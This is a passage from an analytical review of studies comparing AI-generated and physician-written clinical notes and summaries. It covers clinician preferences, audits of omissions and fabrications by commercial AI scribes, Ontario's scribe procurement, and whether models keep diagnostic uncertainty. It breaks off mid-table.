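The AI accounts had twice as many omissions, but the reviewers showed no reliable preference for either kind. Reviewers of every type noticed the difference and rated the AI accounts as less comprehensive, but they seem to have decided that better concision and coherence made up for it.

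The reviewers judged most errors to be minor, and the average error was no more dangerous in an AI account than in a physician's. But the AI accounts had more errors, and reviewers gave them a higher overall score for potential harm, 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7. They thought that 11 errors could cause permanent harm or worse, six in the AI accounts and five in the physicians', and ten of those 11 were omissions. Yet leaving out more did not visibly lower the reviewers' average preference for the AI accounts over 100 stays.

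Which summary clinicians prefer can depend on how they are asked. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, had eight blinded clinicians at a Dutch hospital rate 292 pairs of summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The AI summaries were less complete, more concise and about equally correct. Their conciseness made up for the missing content in the total score, which had a median of 14 out of 15 for both kinds. It did not when the researchers asked whether reviewers would trust each summary for routine clinical use. Both reviewers of a summary said yes for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the AI's.

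*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used 70 simulated primary care records and found that clinicians preferred the human summaries, rating them an average of 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00 for the AI summaries. The human summaries had much less clutter but more important omissions. Accuracy was similar, with raters finding 12 inaccuracies in the human summaries and 11 in the AI summaries. The clutter seems to have lowered ratings more than the omissions did.

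Of the comparisons, this one most closely matches the erosion view, but raters were more willing to accept the AI summaries for clinical use without edits. A developer who asked that question would have got the opposite result. Raters also correctly identified the author about 90% of the time, so the blinding largely failed, and some of the gap in ratings may reflect their opinions of AI.

Clinicians do not always prefer shorter text, either. In *DistillNote*, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) tested whether clinicians' choices match how much useful information a summary keeps. They used language models to reduce hospital admission notes averaging 412 words to summaries averaging 262, 195 or 87 words. Then they trained models to identify patients with heart failure from the full notes or from each kind of summary. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random patient with heart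 failure above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Text | Average words | Average success at identifying heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.94 |
| Long summary | 262 | 0.93 |
| Medium summary | 195 | 0.92 |
| Short summary | 87 | 0.90 |

Two clinicians compared pairs of summaries for 18 notes. They preferred the long summary to the short one in 9 of 12 comparisons for both relevance and usefulness in making decisions, but split 6 to 6 on fabrication. An LLM judge scored the short summaries best on fabrication, although they had lost the most diagnostic information. The clinicians' choices therefore leaned toward the more informative text, but chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time. Much of the short summaries' extra loss also came from one of the three prediction models. A summary could also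 keep every clue to heart failure but omit that a blood thinner had been stopped.

### Accuracy in a single sentence

The expertise view has more support in the emergency department. Doctors there often begin a note with a "one-liner", a sentence that gives the patient's age and sex, relevant history and reason for coming. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, 21 emergency physicians at UCSF compared AI and human one-liners for 99 visits. They rated the AI one-liners higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 against 3.21). They preferred the AI one-liner in 50 cases and the human one in 38, with 11 ties.

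This result is in the same direction as an older, widely cited one. In 2024, Van Veen and colleagues found that clinicians rated AI summaries of radiology reports, progress notes and doctor-patient conversations as good as or better than experts' summaries in 81% of cases. Each of those summaries condensed material from a single encounter, whereas the emergency one-liners drew on several documents from an earlier hospital stay.

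Even so, accuracy was only loosely related to which summary clinicians chose. Excluding ties, the emergency physicians chose the AI's one-liner 57% of the time (95% confidence interval 46% to 67%, which includes an even split), and Palm and colleagues' reviewers chose the AI note 55% of the time. Yet the AI's accuracy score was 0.78 points higher than the humans' in the emergency study and 0.15 points lower in Palm and colleagues' study. If clinicians had chosen mainly on accuracy, the two percentages should have been much further apart.

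The physicians' comments help explain what else mattered. One chose the AI's sentence because the other contained invented history, adding that "accuracy matters even if incomplete." Others chose the human's sentence because it mentioned unstable vital signs, or a past infection that could explain abdominal pain. Another reviewer faulted both sentences because each lacked something useful that the other contained. One sentence left out that a patient with a known deep vein clot was not taking a blood thinner. The reviewer, who had the records open, caught this omission, which is almost the same as the missing apixaban in the invented case of the woman with the cough.

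However, the comparison was biased against the human authors. They wrote their sentences while treating the patients, using what they saw and heard at the bedside, but reviewers checked both sentences against notes from an earlier hospital stay, the same notes available to the AI. A true detail from the bedside could therefore look like a fabrication. The researchers removed 12 comparisons in which the two sentences gave different reasons for the visit, but they still describe the AI's measured advantage as a likely upper bound. Each pair also had only one reviewer, so nobody could check whether another physician would have agreed.

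### What a favorable rating can hide

Comments can also show how much a simple rating leaves out. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians rated 208 summaries from Epic's chart summary tool, 133 positively and 75 negatively. Analysts who sorted the physicians' written comments found 46 complaints about missing information, 5 about fabricated or wrong information and 6 about excessive length.

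Some of the critical comments concerned summaries that the physicians had marked as positive. A developer who trained on the marks alone would have rewarded those summaries along with their faults. One summary failed to mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of its source notes said so. The tool ran on a GPT-4 model from March 2023 that could handle only about 8,000 tokens at a time, and the analysts counted 27 comments about such technical limits. Newer tools can read far more of the chart, so these counts are a poor guide to how much newer tools omit, but they are better evidence that a physician can like a summary while knowing that it is incomplete.

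The study gives two contradictory accounts of the heart valve error mentioned earlier. Its discussion describes a change from "moderate" to "severe", but the physician's comment, reproduced in the same paper, says that the cardiologist wrote "severe" and the summary said "moderate". If the comment is right, the summary made a serious condition look less urgent.

Omissions were also the most common complaint in a Stanford pilot of AI discharge summaries. Physicians who gave feedback on 100 summaries identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and fabrications in 2% (Stanford University, 2026). TechTarget reports that some of the omitted material concerned uncertainty about the diagnosis or competing diagnoses.

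Physicians can rate summaries highly overall even when the summaries do poorly on a specific task. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians found 93.1% of AI chart summaries clinically useful, but only 62.1% effective at highlighting ambiguous or inconsistent information. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot in which resident physicians edited a smaller share of AI summaries than of physicians' summaries, although senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-originated drafts. A developer who treated few edits as a sign of quality would have favored the less accurate drafts.

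### When the reader is a parent

Many AI summaries are for patients and families, whose ratings could also be used for tuning. Han (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, used GPT-4o mini to summarize the progress of 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit. Two cardiologists and two parents of heart patients reviewed each summary, with the original notes available. The parents had no medical background and reviewed summaries about other people's children.

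On a scale from 1 to 4, the parents' average ratings for three questions about helpfulness ranged from 3.25 to 3.36. Cardiologists gave averages of 2.97 for how helpful the summaries would be to a family, 3.19 for accuracy, and 3.04 for completeness. Parents also rated readability at 3.36, although the text was at about a tenth-grade reading level and the prompt had asked for sixth to eighth grade.

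The parents did not rate accuracy, so the study cannot show whether they would have accepted a less accurate summary if it were clearer. It does show that some summaries parents found very helpful were not very helpful to clinicians. If a hospital tuned its summaries to parents' ratings, it would need someone else to check that the medical content was accurate.

### How closely preference follows accuracy

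Together, the six comparisons of AI and human summaries do not show clinicians consistently favoring either accuracy or polish. The last two columns below show which summaries did better according to the studies' own reviewers.

| Comparison | Favored overall | More accurate | More complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues: visit notes | AI, but not reliably | Physicians | AI |
| University of Washington: visit notes | Humans | Humans | Humans |
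| UCSF: discharge summaries | Neither | Physicians | Physicians |
| Mehri and colleagues: discharge summaries | Neither on total score, physicians on trust | No clear difference | Physicians |
| Simulated primary care records | Clinicians | No clear difference | AI |
| UCSF: emergency one-liners | AI, but not reliably | AI | AI |

Reviewers never favored summaries that were worse on both accuracy and completeness, which gives some support to the expertise view. But they leaned toward less accurate notes in one study and less complete summaries in another, and in the UCSF discharge study they had no preference when the AI summaries were worse on both. Preference therefore seems to be a usable guide when one summary is much better than the other, but unreliable when a summary's faults come with compensating strengths.

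Clinicians' everyday ratings may be a worse guide to accuracy than these studies suggest. In most of the studies, reviewers had the source and were specifically asked to judge accuracy. A clinician who rates a note between appointments usually hasn't checked it against the source, though unlike the reviewers, that clinician remembers the visit.

The studies are also too small to detect the slight preferences that training can magnify. If clinicians favored some feature 55 to 45, researchers would need about 780 choices, not counting ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference by the usual statistical standard. Palm and colleagues had 163, and the emergency study had 88. Under the formula for preference training given earlier, that preference would raise the share of a model's drafts with the feature from 50% to 88% at β = 10. None of these researchers trained a model on the choices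 they collected, so their results cannot show whether this would happen, nor can they rule out a preference large enough to cause it.

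## What audits find missing from AI-written notes

Clinicians who compare two summaries can overlook a fact that both leave out. Auditors reduce that risk by starting with a recording or script whose contents they know, then listing what the note omits, invents or gets wrong. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites published fabrication rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread comes from differences between models and tasks, but researchers also count errors in very different ways.

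### Errors in scripts, simulated visits and clinics

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A medical resident read the doctor's lines and a researcher read the patient's while one of two commercial scribes listened. Two residents read each script with each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents then found 127 errors in 31 of the notes.

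The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 for product A and 61 for product B, but the kinds differed. Omissions made up 83% of A's errors and 54% of B's. A left out an average of 2.5 pieces of key information per note, compared with 1.5 for B. However, B had 15 errors involving irrelevant or misplaced text, while A had only four.

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and one free one. They graded each note against a checklist of key facts that two clinical experts had drawn up for the visit. On average, 26.3% of the key facts were missing or wrong, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors.

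| Scribe | Average words | Key facts omitted | Key facts partly or wholly wrong | PDQI-9, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 446 | 13.3% | 3.5% | 35.0 |
| B | 491 | 17.9% | 5.4% | 38.4 |
| C | 516 | 17.3% | 4.8% | 39.4 |
| D | 495 | 18.7% | 4.6% | 35.5 |
| E (free) | 271 | 34.1% | 12.0% | 32.3 |

The free scribe wrote by far the shortest notes and left out the most. Among the other four, A wrote the shortest notes but omitted the least, so length was a poor guide to omissions. A also had the lowest PDQI-9 score of the four. A developer choosing which scribe to imitate by quality score would have picked C, even though C omitted more than A. With only 14 visits, that difference in omissions could be due to chance.

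The lowest rates come from the sentence-level study mentioned earlier, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which found omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. The notes came from 18 versions of a note-writing system, and the scribe company Tortus has built the framework into its own product. The omission rate is much lower than Anderson and colleagues' figures partly because the denominator includes every greeting, repetition and bit of small talk in the transcript, which nobody would want in a note, whereas a checklist contains only facts that an expert thought important.

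*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers real visits at UC Davis Health in California, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and assessed 356 of its 7,545 drafts. They reported omissions, meaning anything they would have included if they had written the note themselves, in 18% of the notes and fabrications in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the draft misattributed or wrongly included something that somebody had said. The physicians typically assessed the drafts about four hours after the visit and did not systematically check the transcript, so they probably missed some omissions.

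### A census of 565 notes

*One note in three*, published in August 2026, is the most detailed of these audits. Fox and colleagues, who also ran the experiment with LLM judges described earlier, put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were British primary care recordings in which actors played the patients, and 45 were simulated American visits. Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40 themselves, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Products B and C worked from audio, while A worked from transcripts and produced two notes from each, in different formats.

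Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, checking for a particular kind of error on each of the first 11 passes and for anything else on the last. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately compared each of those with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they could justify rejecting. GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. This left 618, about one in ten. Many of these describe the same mistake in different words, and Fox and colleagues estimate that they represent about 265 distinct errors.

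Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one verified error. Notes from the British recordings had errors 43% of the time, compared with 17% for notes from the consultations that the researchers had written, so the planted details did not inflate the overall rate. The rate was 21% for product A, 40% for B and 42% for C, but the products can't be ranked fairly on these figures because A was not given audio.

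These were the five largest groups of errors:

| Kind of error | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medications missing or wrong | 111 | 47 | 33 | The note gives half the paracetamol dose that the doctor stated |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | An inaudible name becomes "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis, but the note has only the advice |
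| Vague timing turned into a date | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes a date in August 2026 |
| Examination recorded for a remote visit | 42 | 13 | 10 | The note of a phone call has a physical examination section describing a rash |

The scribes had no patient records. In a hospital, the record would normally supply the patient's name and sex, and the software would have the date of the visit. The share of notes with an error falls to 24.8% when the invented identities and dates are excluded.

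A smaller group of errors does not fit neatly under omission or fabrication. In one case, a doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but two of the products recorded the thumb splint as fitted. Fox and colleagues could not place this error in any published classification. However, *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, lists statements kept after the speaker has corrected them among the faults that clinicians should look for.

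Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A physician on the research team judged 20 of 21 accepted findings genuine, and an independent clinician judged 12 of 12 genuine. The samples also included 13 findings that the models had rated highly important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine. The 31.3% therefore seems to include few false alarms and miss many real errors. But this evidence is limited, because the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw and may have been inclined to agree with any error pointed out to them.

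The physician on the team also reviewed ten rejected omissions, with a different result. The physician considered eight of the rejections fair and abstained on the other two. Fox and colleagues sell tools for evaluating AI, but they used none of their products in the audit. They have published their prompts and findings, but not the notes.

### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

To test how much the strictness of the review mattered, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors, using the same transcripts and settings. The original instruction was to reject any possible error that it could defend as ordinary shorthand, a reasonable inference or clinically unimportant, and to reject whenever it was unsure. The new instruction was to accept any possible error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered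 the record, however minor or arguable.

| Reviewer | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one | Omissions, as a share of accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with a tiebreaker | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The new instruction raised the share of errors accepted from 9.3% to 79.0%. The lenient reviewer accepted all 134 errors that the original panel had accepted in these notes, and 889 more. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 under the same strict instruction had a smaller effect but still doubled the share of notes with an error. Depending on the model and instruction used, the share of these notes reported to contain an error could therefore have been about one in four, more than half or nearly all.

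Fox and colleagues do not treat any of these as the true rate and have no outside standard that could settle it. The lenient figure comes from one model, and all the figures depend on which possible errors the first search found. But the experiment shows why you can't compare a vendor's error rate with a hospital's without knowing how each counted errors. NHS England tells organizations that adopt scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but *One note in three* points out that it sets no standard for calculating that rate. A test of preference training would have the same problem if a developer checked the old model under one instruction and the new model under another, because the change of instruction could easily hide the training's effect.

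### Why omissions can be 23% of errors or 86%

| Audit | Omissions | Additions or fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 83% and 54% of errors, by product | 4% and 11% of errors |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76% of errors; 20% of key facts | 3% of key facts, including wrong statements |
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | 18% of notes | 11.5% of notes |
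| Fox and colleagues | 23% of errors; 15.4% of notes | 29% of errors |

In an earlier test of notes written by ChatGPT-4, which Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up an even higher share of errors, at 86%. This figure and the 23% can both be right, because the share of omissions depends on how many other errors are counted. If a batch of notes contains ten omissions and ten fabrications, omissions are half the errors. If the developer then fixes eight of the fabrications, omissions become 83% of the errors, though the notes leave out exactly as much as before. A high share of omissions could therefore reflect a company's efforts to reduce fabrication.

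The strict review in the census also rejected a larger share of omissions than of fabrications. The models confirmed 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. Fabrications are fairly easy to confirm because the reviewer only has to check whether the fact is in the transcript. To confirm an omission, the reviewer must also decide that the fact belonged in the note. If the models had confirmed omissions at the same rate as fabrications, the dedicated search for omissions would have yielded about 315 instead of 78. Together with the 65 from the general search, these would have made up about 44% of all verified errors.

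Most of the omissions that the models rejected seem to have been minor. Among possible errors that they rated highly important, they accepted omissions about as often as errors in general (15.3% against 15.7%). But they also seem to have rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. When Fox and colleagues had a model recheck 40 rejected omissions, it attributed ten of the rejections to this. Under that rule, a scribe that mentions an allergy in the patient's history has not omitted it, even if the allergy list is blank and a colleague reads only the list.

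Anderson and colleagues' method probably had the opposite effect. A checklist of facts that should be in a note is very good at revealing omissions, but it can miss an invented fact that isn't on the list. Products also differ. In Biro and colleagues' study, the same reviewers, using the same definitions, found shares 29 percentage points apart for the two scribes.

Two audits that used the same unit had much closer results. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor and colleagues found omissions in 18%. The similarity could be a coincidence, since two language models instructed to reject are very different reviewers from a physician remembering a visit.

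### Twenty scribes in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) counts vendors instead of notes. Before approving scribes for doctors to buy, a provincial agency called Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals reviewed the notes that came back. All 20 of the vendors that won approval had produced at least one kind of error:

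- Nine fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one that the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

A chart in the auditor's report shows six of 20 vendors under "incomplete information", because it counts only those whose notes fell short in both tests. The chart makes omission look like the rarest of the three problems, but by the count in the text it was the most common.

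Two recordings per vendor are far too few to estimate an error rate. The results may also make the products look better than they are, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises and could have processed a recording several times before submitting a note, though they had to attest that the notes were unedited. According to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred while the province was testing the scribes, not in appointments. But Supply Ontario went on to approve these products.

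Note accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still won approval. Supply Ontario disagreed with the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future. A company developing its scribe to win these contracts would have had little reason to put fidelity first.

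### Omissions that could change care

Many omissions are trivial. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to rate each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Of the 64 notes with omissions, 45 got a 1 or a 2, for lapses such as failing to mention a supplement. Seven, or 2% of all the notes assessed, got a 4 or a 5. One of these notes left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, and another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. Fabrications were less common than omissions, but a larger share of them, nine out of 41, got a 4 or a 5.

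Anderson and colleagues had two clinicians judge the potential harm, with more worrying results. The average note contained three errors that could cause moderate or severe harm. Of the 13 most serious errors across all the notes, nine involved omissions and five involved medications. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. Another, summarizing a diabetic emergency, did not mention the patient's lethargy, a sign of an altered mental state. The one error the clinicians thought could be fatal was in a note about a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The doctor had decided on immediate admission and a specific antibiotic, but the free scribe wrote that admission would be considered and antibiotics would wait until someone had confirmed an infection.

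In the census, Fox and colleagues had models use a written scale to grade whether each verified error could plausibly change treatment or safety. The models judged that 96 of the 111 findings about allergies and medications could, as could 52 of the 53 missing diagnoses, but only six of 16 cases in which the note dropped advice about time off work. These proportions are high partly because earlier steps had already discarded unimportant errors. An invented fact can be just as dangerous as a missing one. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Someone who trusted the note might withhold aspirin from a patient having a heart attack.

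The average harm from errors can be low even when a few are serious. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, on 100 emergency visits. It reports that the summaries omitted clinically relevant information but that the errors had a low potential for harm on average. In a review cited by *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, only one of 30 medical summarization studies analyzed the risks to patients.

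### How much of this could tuning explain?

Everyone who condenses a visit or a record leaves something out. Physicians' discharge summaries in the UCSF comparison averaged 0.86 omissions each. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated physicians' notes 4.16 out of 5 for completeness and the AI's 4.00. Some of the omissions the audits found would therefore have occurred whatever the developers had done.

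Other omissions happen before the model writes anything. The notes in *Ambient scribe in general practice* were generally longer than those that general practitioners wrote themselves, but they recorded fewer details about symptoms, even after the doctors had added to them. Interviews suggested that the scribe often summarized the physical examination badly because the doctors had not said their findings aloud in enough detail. Speech recognition also loses information. In Anderson and colleagues' study, the commercial scribes' transcripts contained an average of 14 errors per visit, of which about a fifth, or roughly three, affected the note. The average note had 16 errors, so most of them probably arose when the language model wrote it.

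The five scribes often left out different facts. If the remaining omissions were due only to keeping notes short, we would expect the scribes to drop much the same facts, starting with the least important. All five got 36% of the key facts right, and all five missed or misstated 4%. For the other 60%, some scribes were right and others were not. When one scribe lost a fact, at least one other nearly always recorded it, often in a note of similar length. This suggests that many of the omissions were avoidable, though it doesn't prove that a single short note could have held all the facts.

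Some of the differences between scribes may be due to chance. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, ChatGPT-4 wrote three notes from each transcript and got only 53% of the facts right across all three. A scribe that leaves out a fact might include it in a second note from the same recording.

Prompts and templates can also cause or prevent omissions without any preference training. Refining the prompts and workflow brought Asgari and colleagues' major error rates below those previously reported for human note-takers. In the census, all 53 findings in the missing-diagnosis group came from product A, in both of its note formats. That pattern could come from a template with no place for the doctor's impression, or from a model that had learned from notes without an impression.

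Anderson and colleagues think that differences in training, fine-tuning and templates probably explain part of the variation between scribes, but they could not separate these causes. Biro and colleagues describe vendors' algorithms as often "proprietary, opaque", and Fox and colleagues could not obtain even version numbers for the three products they tested. Comparing a model before and after preference training, as described earlier, could isolate the training's effect on omissions if the notes were the same length. If the tuned model still left out more of the important facts, neither brevity nor poor audio could explain it. If the tuned model wrote shorter notes, an auditor could tell the original model to be equally brief and check whether it dropped the same facts.

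## Whether summaries keep the doubt in the source

An audit that counts missing and invented facts can easily overlook a lost hedge, because the summary may have dropped only a word like "possible". The erosion view predicts that hedges will disappear from summaries, while the expertise view predicts that clinicians will protect them.

### What hedges do in medicine

Hedges point to the next test and also rank the possible explanations. "Possible pneumonia, cannot exclude embolism" puts pneumonia first but says a clot is still possible. If antibiotics fail, a colleague who reads that knows what else to consider, while one who reads only "pneumonia" may assume a clot has been ruled out. *Implicit expression of uncertainty*, a study of how physicians hand over patients, argues that safety depends partly on whether the receiving physician can tell how certain the other physician is.

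Hedges are common in some kinds of record. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) studied 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which about 15% of the findings were tentative. They used four language models to pick the sentence that sounded more certain in each of many pairs, then used the results to rank 42 common phrases from most certain ("most likely") to least certain ("less likely"). Six physicians also judged 50 pairs of phrases, and their answers matched the ranking between 66% and 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

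Physicians therefore broadly agree on what hedges mean, but not always on the exact degree of certainty. *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer center, found a similar pattern. Radiologists gave "suggestive of" an average certainty score of 7.8 and referring physicians gave it 7.6, but individuals' scores for such terms varied widely. Changing "probable" to "likely" in a summary probably does little damage, but dropping the word leaves a claim that the doctor did not make.

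Doubt is also hard to count. The most common hedge in the X-ray reports was "or", as in "pneumonia or fluid", and most lists of hedging words would either miss it or count every "or" in the document. Context matters too, since "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" convey different levels of certainty, as Rabaey and colleagues point out. Both main studies of hedges in clinical summaries and notes used fixed lists of words.

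### How often models drop hedges

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether language models keep the certainty expressed in the text they are given. They collected 1,200 documents: sections of discharge summaries, sections of radiology reports, and whole pathology reports. Using software, they found 9,184 statements that paired a medical finding with a phrase showing how sure the writer was, and they sorted these into five levels of certainty.

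| Level | Typical phrases | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "possible", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Only something to check | "rule out", "workup for" | 706 |

Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) each wrote a brief summary of every document for the clinician taking over the patient's care, and rewrote the document in plain language for the patient. Each model did both tasks twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a longer prompt that included, among other instructions, one not to turn hedged statements into definite ones.

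Du and colleagues report two main measures. Target retention is the share of the source's statements whose finding appears in the output. Uncertainty retention is the share of those retained statements that still have the right level of certainty. Multiplying the two gives the share of all the source's statements that appear with the right level of certainty. For Gemini's summaries with the ordinary prompt, target retention was 50.0% and uncertainty retention was 45.6%, so the combined share was about 23%. The table gives this share for every model and task.

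| Model | Summary, ordinary prompt | Summary, told to keep hedges | Patient version, ordinary prompt | Patient version, told to keep hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 42% | 11% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23% | 39% | 18% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24% | 33% | 18% | 24% |

When the summaries changed how certain a statement was, they nearly always made it more certain. Of every 100 statements in the source, Gemini's ordinary summaries left out 50, expressed 23 correctly and stated 19 as fact, for example by changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". They made two or three more certain without removing all doubt, and about one less certain. The published categories do not account for the remaining four or five.

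Gemini could usually identify the hedges it had failed to keep. When Du and colleagues gave it 500 short extracts and asked how certain each writer was, it chose the right level 78% of the time. They suggest that the model can identify doubt reasonably well but gives it a low priority when producing brief, fluent text.

BERTScore, a standard quality score that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, would not have revealed the problem. It rose only from 84.7% for Gemini's ordinary summaries to 86.5% for those written with the longer prompt, while the share of statements kept at the right level rose from 23% to 39%.

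The prompt's effect on hedges was smaller than that rise suggests, because the longer prompt also told the model to preserve the source's "level of detail". Gemini's summaries mentioned 62% of the findings, up from 50%. Had they still mentioned only 50%, better hedging would have raised the share from 23% to about 31%. Roughly half the improvement therefore came from including more findings, which may have made the summaries longer.

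### Why 23% is not an error rate

The 77% covers more than doubts that the summaries got wrong. It includes omissions, some of them intended, because the prompt asked for a brief summary. More than a third of the statements were plain negations, such as "no fracture", and the next clinician could do without many of them. Du and colleagues do not report results for each level separately, so the figure for hedged diagnoses could be higher or lower than 77%.

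The labels are also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 891 statements and judged 82% correct. The word lists also overlap, with "possible" and "could be" appearing under both "possibly present" and "only something to check". A model could therefore keep the original wording and still seem to have changed the level of certainty.

Du and colleagues explain how they located findings in the models' output, but not how they judged the certainty each one expressed. If they used the same word lists, they would have penalized some faithful rewording. "Your doctors are still checking whether you have pneumonia" is a good plain-language version of "rule out pneumonia", but it contains none of the listed phrases, so they could have counted it as a flat assertion. This would most affect the patient versions, which had the worst scores.

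The three models were also fairly small or cheap ones from 2025. A more recent experiment found that models nearly always kept the hedge when they kept the diagnosis. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) added a tentative diagnosis, not otherwise mentioned, to real hospital records. Other models then read each record and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The main model tested, Gemma 4, repeated the added diagnosis in 25% of cases if it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% if it does not.

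No more than 0.6% of the summaries stated the diagnosis as confirmed. Even if Gemma 4 wrote all of those, it would have removed the doubt from fewer than 4% of the diagnoses it repeated. In Du and colleagues' test, Gemini removed the doubt from 38% of the findings it kept.

Newer models may explain part of that gap, but the two experiments also measured different things. Liu and colleagues used an LLM judge, which can recognize a reworded hedge, and a clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries agreed with it on 22. The diagnoses they added were all explicitly unresolved. The older benchmark includes phrases such as "consistent with", which a summarizer might drop with little change in meaning. The comparison suggests that models keep clear, prominent hedges much better than the 2025 figures imply, but neither experiment shows how well today's commercial scribes do.

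Scribes face another difficulty because they work from speech. A doctor who would write "cannot exclude embolism" might tell the patient, "I mean, it could maybe be a clot, I'm not totally sure." A scribe has to cut some of those words while keeping the doubt they express. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that condensing transcripts of Japanese medical videos tended to remove conversational hedges. Formal hedges increased, but by less than conversational ones fell. The speakers were addressing YouTube viewers rather than patients, so the finding is only a hint of what may happen in a consultation.

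None of this shows that preference training causes the loss, because the experiments tested only finished models, with no earlier versions for comparison. Du and colleagues suspect that models learn from texts whose writers removed hedges for simplicity. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models tend to favor decisive wording over expressions of uncertainty, which would fit with reward models' bias against hedges.

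### What clinicians do to hedges in drafts

Zhou and colleagues compared drafts with signed notes and found that clinicians more often added hedges than removed them. If clinicians disliked doubt, they would presumably remove it from the drafts they edit. The study covered 62,811 note sections from a University of California pilot of two commercial scribes. In the sentences that clinicians had reworded, the researchers used a list of 536 hedging expressions to count hedges in the words taken out and in the words that replaced them.

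The number of hedges rose from 6,990 to 10,381, an increase of 49%. When each section was scored by whether the changes made it more or less certain, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 more certain. At face value, this is strong evidence that clinicians want summaries to express more doubt than the software's drafts do.

But the clinicians' replacements were also longer than the text they replaced, averaging 5.45 words per section instead of 3.8, an increase of 43%. Longer text usually contains more hedges, even if the writer isn't trying to express more doubt. Multiplying these averages by the number of sections gives approximate word totals, which we can use to estimate how often hedges occurred.

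| Text | Words | Hedges | Hedges per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft wording that clinicians replaced | 239,000 | 6,990 | 2.9 |
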